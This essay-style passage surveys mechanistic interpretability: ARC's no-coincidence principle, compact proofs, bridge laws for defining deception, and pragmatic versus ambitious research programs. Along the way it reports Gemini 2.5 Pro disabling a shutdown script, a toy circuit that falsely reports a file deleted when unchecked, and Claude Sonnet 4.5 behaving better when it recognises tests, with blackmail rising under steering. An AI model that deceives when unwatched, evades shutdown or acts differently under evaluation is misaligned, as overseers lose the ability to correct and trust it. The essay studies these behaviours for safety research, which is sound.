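ARC's reply to the obfuscation argument is similar. ARC believes that any method that has to withstand an adversary must involve watching training. The example supports ARC's view that a record is valuable, but doesn't show that a record of training would be as easy to use. Training starts from random weights, so there is no readable original to publish, as there is for a scrambled program. But the obfuscation argument proves only that some weights could be unreadable, and it gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces them.

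A description of how a model was trained might also be far shorter than its weights. ARC's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine its weights, but using this description means repeating the training. ARC therefore suggests a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but faster to run.

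### Reasons to expect an explanation

ARC bases its optimism on the no-coincidence principle, which holds that if a system does something wildly unlikely by a rough calculation, there must be a structural reason. ARC gives the example of a random reversible circuit, whose input can always be recovered from its output. If the circuit has ten wires, each carrying a 0 or a 1, and behaves like a random rearrangement of its 1,024 possible inputs, the chance that it leaves every input unchanged is 1 in 1,024!, or about 1 in 10²⁶⁴⁰. Anyone who found a circuit that did this would look for a reason, and might find that its second half undoes its first half.

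This principle need not contradict the view that some true claims have no short proof. It implies only that surprising behaviour has a reason, and a reason can make a behaviour unsurprising without guaranteeing it for every input. If a model's error rate is about what a rough calculation predicts, there may be nothing further to explain, even though a proof of the exact rate could be very long.

The principle is a conjecture, and ARC acknowledges that little supports it for trained networks. ARC says it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

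Even if every surprising behaviour has an explanation, people may not be able to follow it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important about the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time and good tools. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. The principle would be false if models relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect a model's behaviour but have no workable translation into human terms.

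They argue that interpretability can succeed only if at least the weak form of the principle is true, but they offer no arguments for the principle itself. They invite others to define its terms and then prove or refute it. One of those terms, the "explanatory complexity class" that picks out the suitable systems, has no definition yet, so for now the principle is better seen as a statement of what the field is betting on than as evidence for it. If a model used alien concepts, a proof-checking program could still verify a theorem about them without understanding them, but people might not recognise what the theorem was about.

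### What AI provers save

Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the reduction could be done with sufficient effort, which at the time meant human effort. Since then, AI systems have become very good at writing proofs. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, describes OpenAI's October release of 372 mathematical results, some with computer-checked proofs in Lean. Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), also comes with a Lean proof.

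This removes much of the labour of devising each new proof by hand. But the handwritten argument was only a small part of the compact proofs for small transformers. The rest was computation, which still has to be run when an AI prover writes the argument. If a certificate needs 10³⁰ operations, a machine that does 10¹⁸ per second will take about 32,000 years, however quickly the argument was written.

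A prover can reduce the computation only by finding a better argument, though this may help a great deal. The cubic proof replaced an infeasible computation with a quick one, and AI systems may find many such ideas that people would miss. But they can't shorten a proof below its minimum length, and nobody knows what that is for a large network.

AI provers also make it easier to have a proof without understanding it. The day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson wrote that humans apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent weeks studying the proof with colleagues and an AI model before giving talks to explain it. Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT carries the label "Human understanding: some parts". Someone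 also has to confirm that the computer checked the right statement. Szeider did this for OpenAI's refutation of ETH, and found that the Lean statement expresses the intended result with a slightly weaker bound. No one can do the same for a claim such as "this model never deceives its user", because it has no agreed specification to compare the formal statement with.

### Can "deceives" be put in circuit terms?

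A proof can't conclude that a network "deceives" unless some premise connects that word to the network. The philosopher Ernest Nagel described this requirement for the sciences in 1961. If one theory uses terms that another lacks, we need bridge laws connecting the two vocabularies to derive the first theory's laws from the second.

Heat in a gas is the standard example. For N molecules with average kinetic energy E in a volume V, mechanics gives the pressure p:

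pV = ⅔·N·E

Temperature does not appear in this equation. The bridge law that introduces it is E = (3/2)·k·T, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Substituting this for E gives pV = N·k·T, the ideal gas law. A reduction of deception would need a similar law, such as "the model is deceiving its user exactly when these features are active in this pattern". Reduction isn't guaranteed to succeed even in physics. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that it is not generally known whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from those of particle physics, and they warn that circuits might likewise be too low a level for the questions people care about.

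Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that many higher-level terms have no neat bridge law because physically different things can fall under the same term, which makes the terms "multiply realisable". For example, a payment may involve coins, a banknote or a signed cheque. No physical property belongs to all payments and only to payments, so a physical definition of "payment" would be an endless list of alternatives.

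The same can happen in very small networks. Suppose a model has to report whether it has deleted a file. Let f be 1 if the file still exists, and e be 1 if someone is going to check. The model reports "deleted" (r = 1) unless the file exists and someone will check. Two circuits that do this are:

r = 1 − ReLU(f + e − 1)

r = (1 − f) + ReLU(f − e)

| File exists | Someone will check | Report | Unit in first circuit | Unit in second circuit |
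|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Deleted (true) | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | Deleted (true) | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | Deleted (false) | 0 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | Not deleted (true) | 1 | 0 |

In the second circuit, the hidden unit is active exactly when the report is false, so a monitor could detect false reports by watching that unit. In the first circuit, the only hidden unit is active when the model correctly reports that the file exists, and it is off during a false report and during two of the true ones. A rule such as "deception is the activity of a unit that overrides the truth" would identify deception in the second circuit but miss it in the first, although the two circuits behave identically.

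The circuits also don't determine whether a false report is a lie. Suppose that e instead indicates whether the model's information about the file is reliable. The weights and outputs stay the same, but the model now outputs "deleted" whenever it lacks reliable evidence that the file exists. Few people would call this careless default deception. A bridge law would therefore have to specify what e stands for, which depends on how the model's inputs relate to the world as well as on its weights.

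One reply to Fodor, which David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim developed, is that reductions can be local. Temperature is average kinetic energy in a gas but not in a vacuum containing radiation, and the reduction still holds for gases. Similarly, someone could define deception for just one model, which would be enough for a guarantee about that model. But the separate circuits for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 suggest that a single model may do the same thing in different ways depending on the input's phrasing, so even a local definition could become a long list of circuits.

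A more promising approach is to define deception by the roles that a model's internal states play, and then find which parts play those roles in each model. The definition might require one state that represents whether a statement is true, another that predicts what the user will believe, and a process by which the second overrides the first in the model's answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three conditions for activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and inserting activations from an input that has the property must be able to make the model treat an input without it as if it had it. The conditions don't mention a particular circuit, so they can apply to models that are built differently. They are also specific enough to test by experiment, although a theorem would need exact thresholds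 and a precise set of inputs.

A definition like this only partly links circuits to behaviour, because people interact with systems that can include tools, stored notes and other models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a feature inside a model may only be a pointer to a process elsewhere in the system. If an assistant keeps a plan to mislead the user in a file and reads it back when needed, the model's circuits would show that it consults the file, but one would have to read the file to learn the plan.

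## Does interpretability need a foundation of this kind?

To find out whether some activations represent deception, researchers need examples of deception that they can already recognise from what a model says and does. Their interpretation of the activations therefore depends on claims about behaviour, whereas Olah and colleagues hoped that circuits would support such claims.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* defines foundationalism as the view that some beliefs need no support from other beliefs, and that everything else we are justified in believing ultimately rests on them. The main argument for it concerns chains of reasons. Someone who expects rain because of a forecast needs a reason to trust the forecast, and then a reason to accept that reason. The chain can't go on forever, because nobody can work through infinitely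 many reasons. It also can't loop back, because a belief can't be evidence for itself. So it has to end in a belief that needs no support from others.

Coherentists deny that reasons have to form a chain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, they think beliefs are supported by how well they fit together, much as several witnesses can secure a verdict when none could alone. The philosopher Ernest Sosa contrasts the foundationalist's pyramid with the coherentist's raft. People on a raft have to repair it at sea. They can replace any part, but only while standing on the others.

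The main worry about coherentism is that a set of beliefs can be coherent and still be false. Another equally coherent set may also contradict it. Circuit researchers have met this problem in practice, for example in the tiny XOR network with 85 valid circuits and hundreds of interpretations of each. Many philosophers therefore prefer weak foundationalism, a compromise in which some beliefs have a little support of their own and coherence adds to it.

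### How a curve detector gets its name

Much of the evidence that a unit in InceptionV1 detects curves comes from its responses to images, so its name already relies on behaviour, though only that of one unit and not the whole network. The evidence from the weights relies on the names of other units. The unit's positive weights from an early curve detector form an arc, but this suggests curve detection only if the earlier unit responds to small pieces of curve. Olah and colleagues say that weights become meaningful "once you understand what features they're connecting together". Similarly, the fact that circle detectors use the unit supports its name only if they really detect circles.

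These claims seem to support one another more than they rest on a foundation, but they are still tied to the input. The first layer's weights apply directly to pixels, so we can write down exactly what a first-layer unit computes without naming any features. We could also write each later unit as a formula in pixels, but the formulas would soon become enormous, and none would contain the term "curve".

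Weak foundationalism probably describes the actual research best. Suppose we initially give a unit a 10% chance of being a curve detector, and it passes three independent tests, each of which a curve detector is four times as likely to pass as another unit. The odds go from 1:9 to 64:9, or about 88%. If the second and third tests only repeat the first in another form, the odds rise to just 4:9, or about 31%. And if other units are as likely to pass as curve detectors, the chance stays at 10% even though the tests agree.

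*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes how researchers made a mistake of this kind with BERT, an early language model. The sentences that most strongly activated one neuron seemed to share a clear pattern. In a different collection of text, the neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentences, which lacked that pattern. The original sentences had shared it partly because they came from the same source.

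### What the weights support without names

A defender of foundations can reply that only the names we give to units need this kind of support. If a unit's activation is 2 and its weight to the next unit is 0.5, the first unit adds 1 to the next unit's input, whatever either unit detects.

For claims with a complete specification, the weights and the rules of arithmetic form a foundation, provided that the program checking the proof works correctly. The theorem about the small network M(2,2) refers only to weights, inputs and outputs. Gross and colleagues found short proofs by using the observation that their transformers attend more to larger numbers, but the proofs would be just as valid if nobody had described the pattern in those words.

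This foundation is secure but narrow. Philosophers had the same difficulty when they tried to build all knowledge on beliefs that cannot be mistaken, such as "I exist". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such beliefs are arguably far too few to support much else. It also discusses the principle that evidence justifies a person in believing a conclusion only if the person is justified both in accepting the evidence and in thinking that it makes the conclusion probable. A palm reader may measure the lines on a hand correctly and still have no reason to think that they predict how long someone will live. Likewise, a researcher can know for certain that an activation is 3.2, but needs examples to show that 3.2 means the model thinks it is being tested.

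Some philosophers reject the second half of that principle because they think people can have good reasons they can't defend. But researchers who publish a claim about a model have to defend it, so they can hardly avoid the requirement.

None of this rules out the more modest foundation that Olah described later, a level researchers can return to when they need to check something. That level can be the best basis for a check even if it is itself open to revision. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as currently relying more on human judgement of experiments than on compact mathematical principles. It adds that researchers don't yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description, and proposes that a mathematical theory of training could help make their assumptions precise.

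### Full understanding or useful methods

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that researchers can do valuable work without complete explanations. They announced that their team had turned away from reverse-engineering whole networks. They now measure progress by proxy tasks, which are practical problems in today's models that resemble problems they expect in future ones. For example, one group trains a hidden goal into a model, and a second group tries to discover it.

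Their experience with sparse autoencoders is a good argument for this approach. They spent much of 2024 on these networks, partly on reducing the approximation error, but could not tell how much a smaller error mattered. Practical tasks were more informative. They had expected a classifier built from sparse features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. Autoencoders did, however, help researchers discover things they had not thought to look for.

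Nanda and colleagues also no longer believe that examining a model's internals is inherently more rigorous than studying its outputs. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested it was confused about whether the problems or the shutdown took priority. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they saw no need to trace a circuit.

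Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers behind the weight-sparse transformers, defends the more ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares partial methods to debugging with print statements, which show a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several false assumptions at once. He also argues that people who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. This matters most for future models, because nobody can run a proxy task on them yet.

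Gao thinks that ambitious research can measure its progress too. One test is to replace a feature's activations with those predicted from a written explanation and see whether the model still performs well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures that he and others can devise, so researchers have to use weaker measures. This could mean that the field still has far to go, or it could be a reason to doubt that it will succeed.

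A commenter on Gao's essay questioned what "full understanding" means, since no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even if a person only has to answer one question at a time, a fully reliable answer requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could make it wrong. If a well-supported but fallible answer is enough, the ambitious goal starts to look like the pragmatic one. Gao could reply that fallible answers differ greatly in quality, and that a tested circuit is better evidence than a correlation. The commenter agrees that ambitious methods are more likely to carry over to very different systems, but finds robust answers hard to get in practice, partly because other parts of a model can compensate when researchers remove one.

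ARC avoids the limits of human memory by handing the explanation to an algorithm. Its explanations also avoid the regress of labels because they don't need names for features. In AlgZoo, ARC complains that ambitious researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. ARC's failure on a network with 432 weights makes this complaint credible, but is also the best evidence against ARC's optimism.

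A critic in the comments on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* liked many of ARC's ideas but wanted ARC to test and improve the assumptions behind existing methods rather than treat its approach as the foundation of a universal theory of interpretability. ARC called this probably the best critique of its agenda it had read, but its ambitions have since grown. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano groups ARC's work with interpretability ambitious enough that developers could train models against its results. He argues that less ambitious forms may detect misalignment without giving developers a good way to fix it.

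Part of this dispute is about what counts as success. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes explanations that describe what is in a model from explanations that only serve a purpose, such as prediction or control. It warns that researchers often claim the first after showing only the second. For example, a small classifier can learn to predict a label from a model's activations, but similar classifiers can also learn randomly assigned labels, so the classifier's success doesn't show that the model has the concept behind the label. Nanda and colleagues can accept this limitation because they mostly need methods that work, but Gao can't because he wants to know why they work.

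*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the two kinds of research can't thrive side by side. When researchers judge interpretability against easier methods that ignore a model's internals, only work that scores well survives, whether or not it produces understanding. In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter similarly doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the practical benefits of their theories. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Nanda and colleagues leave room for curiosity, but they recommend setting a time limit in advance and then testing the result on a practical task. They say the right limit varies, and their own team aims for two weeks. That seems too short for work like the curve detector project, although they don't say that ambitious research should stop.

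### Starting from the top

Hendrycks and Hiscott reject building up from circuits. They argue that in complex systems such as weather and the mind, the useful regularities appear at a higher level, and looking at the details can even mislead. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up the contributions of single neurons.

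Their argument about compression is more specific. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might fill a kilobyte, a billion times less. If an explanation that short captured everything the model does, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same. The explanation has to leave something out, probably the unusual cases, where many risks arise.

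Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthen or weaken those patterns. They report that researchers have used it to make models more honest and more resistant to attack. They also note that models often keep their overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that studying single components reveals less than studying how they are organised.

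A single pattern, however, compresses a model even more than a circuit does. If leaving out unusual cases is dangerous, summarising honesty as one direction has the same problem. The comparison with weather is also inconclusive. Forecasters don't track molecules, but they rely on physical laws about how air moves and exchanges heat, and nobody has comparable laws for language models. A compact explanation also need not cover everything, because researchers may only want to establish one property, as a proof does.

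Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, agree that dividing a system into pieces and studying them separately doesn't show how the whole works. They recommend combining strategies from the life sciences to find out how a system's parts are organised, rather than abandoning mechanisms. Biologists, for example, study both cells and whole animals, and use each to correct mistakes about the other.

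Google DeepMind's change of direction gave the sceptics some support. Hendrycks called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Nanda and colleagues don't go that far, and still regard full reverse-engineering as one bet among several.

### More than one standard

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on several schools in the philosophy of science to propose a list of virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. A good explanation fits the data, makes testable predictions, connects observations that seemed unrelated and appeals to general laws where it can. They also count usefulness as a form of fruitfulness, which is success beyond the problem the explanation was designed for.

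One of the virtues is being hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give each explanation E a score:

score(E) = log(probability of the data if E is true) − complexity of E

An explanation is hard to vary if no small change improves its score, which is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives the data minus its length in bits. Suppose an account of a unit takes 50 bits to write down and gives the observed activations a probability of 2⁻³⁰. Its score is −30 − 50 = −80. Adding an exception for photographs of cats takes another 15 bits. If the exception raises the probability to 2⁻²⁰, the score falls to −85, so the exception is probably ad hoc. If it raises the probability to 2⁻¹⁰, the score improves to −75 and the exception belongs in the explanation.

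Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that rigour matters but can't be the only standard. They favour compact proofs, but they think explanations can only be refuted, never proved true. Even when a proof gives a tight bound, another explanation might support an equally tight one.

A list of virtues doesn't include a rule for resolving conflicts between them. Coherentists have the same problem. The philosopher Laurence BonJour, for example, proposed five criteria for coherence but said little about how to combine them when one set of beliefs does better on some and worse on others. Even simplicity is ambiguous, since the explanation with the fewest parts may not have the shortest description.

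Work from 2026 makes some of these standards more precise, but they still require judgement. Gauderis and colleagues divide the length of an explanation into an objective part, which depends on the model's structure, and a subjective part, which depends on the interpreter's perspective. Barez and colleagues propose assessing interpretability results on separate dimensions, including how much of a behaviour they explain, whether they survive a change of random seed or phrasing, and whether people can use them.

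### Does a model behave well only when it thinks it is being tested?

Anthropic ran into this question when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. As Google DeepMind describes the case, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore looked for a direction in the activations that represented being tested. The most effective method was also one of the simplest. It compares the activations on one pair of contrasting prompts:

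v = activations on the test-like prompt − activations on the other prompt

Subtracting a multiple of v at runtime should make the model less likely to treat a situation as a test. When the team did this, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

For Nanda and colleagues, this is the kind of answer that matters. It showed before the model's release that the original tests were misleading, although the researchers understood little of what was happening inside the model. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses it as a leading example of why simple methods should be tried first. Hendrycks and Hiscott could also cite this result in support of the top-down approach, since the method changes a pattern across many neurons and doesn't trace a circuit.

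But even with steering, the model behaved well about 92% of the time, so the result doesn't show that it behaves well *only* when it thinks it is being tested. The rate of misbehaviour without awareness of tests could be higher, because the steering only partly suppressed that awareness, or lower, because subtracting a vector can have side effects. Nanda and colleagues mention that several vectors stopped the model from talking about tests without leading it to blackmail, one of the misbehaviours in question. Either the model still recognised the tests without mentioning them, or the vectors that did lead to blackmail also changed something else.

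Someone who wants a foundation in circuits would ask for the mechanism. For the small networks that report whether a file has been deleted, one can work out everything from the weights except whether the input e stands for "someone will check". For a language model, one would have to find the features that signal a test, trace how they affect the model's decisions, and show that no other route has the same effect. Gao thinks full understanding would be most valuable in such cases, where behaviour alone can't distinguish the hypotheses. Nobody has yet produced an explanation this complete for a leading model.

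ARC would want an estimate of how the model behaves when the signs of a test are missing. Christiano gives a similar example in which the explanation of a model's accuracy in training depends on the model's belief that it is in training. An algorithm could use this explanation to predict that the accuracy will fall elsewhere. A related idea is to flag any answer that looks good for a different reason than usual. ARC's Mike Winer acknowledges that nobody has turned this idea into a precise conjecture, and it is mostly on hold. ARC's answer would be the most informative, but there is no evidence yet that anyone can obtain it for a language model.

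Researchers using Ayonrinde and Jaburi's approach would compare two explanations of the 8%: that steering removed the model's suspicion, or that it damaged the model's judgement. If steering only removes suspicion, it should change little in a situation with no signs of a test, but if it damages judgement, misbehaviour should still increase there. The experiment would require situations that the model takes to be real. Nanda and colleagues consider realistic enough examples very difficult to construct, which is one reason they favour steering.
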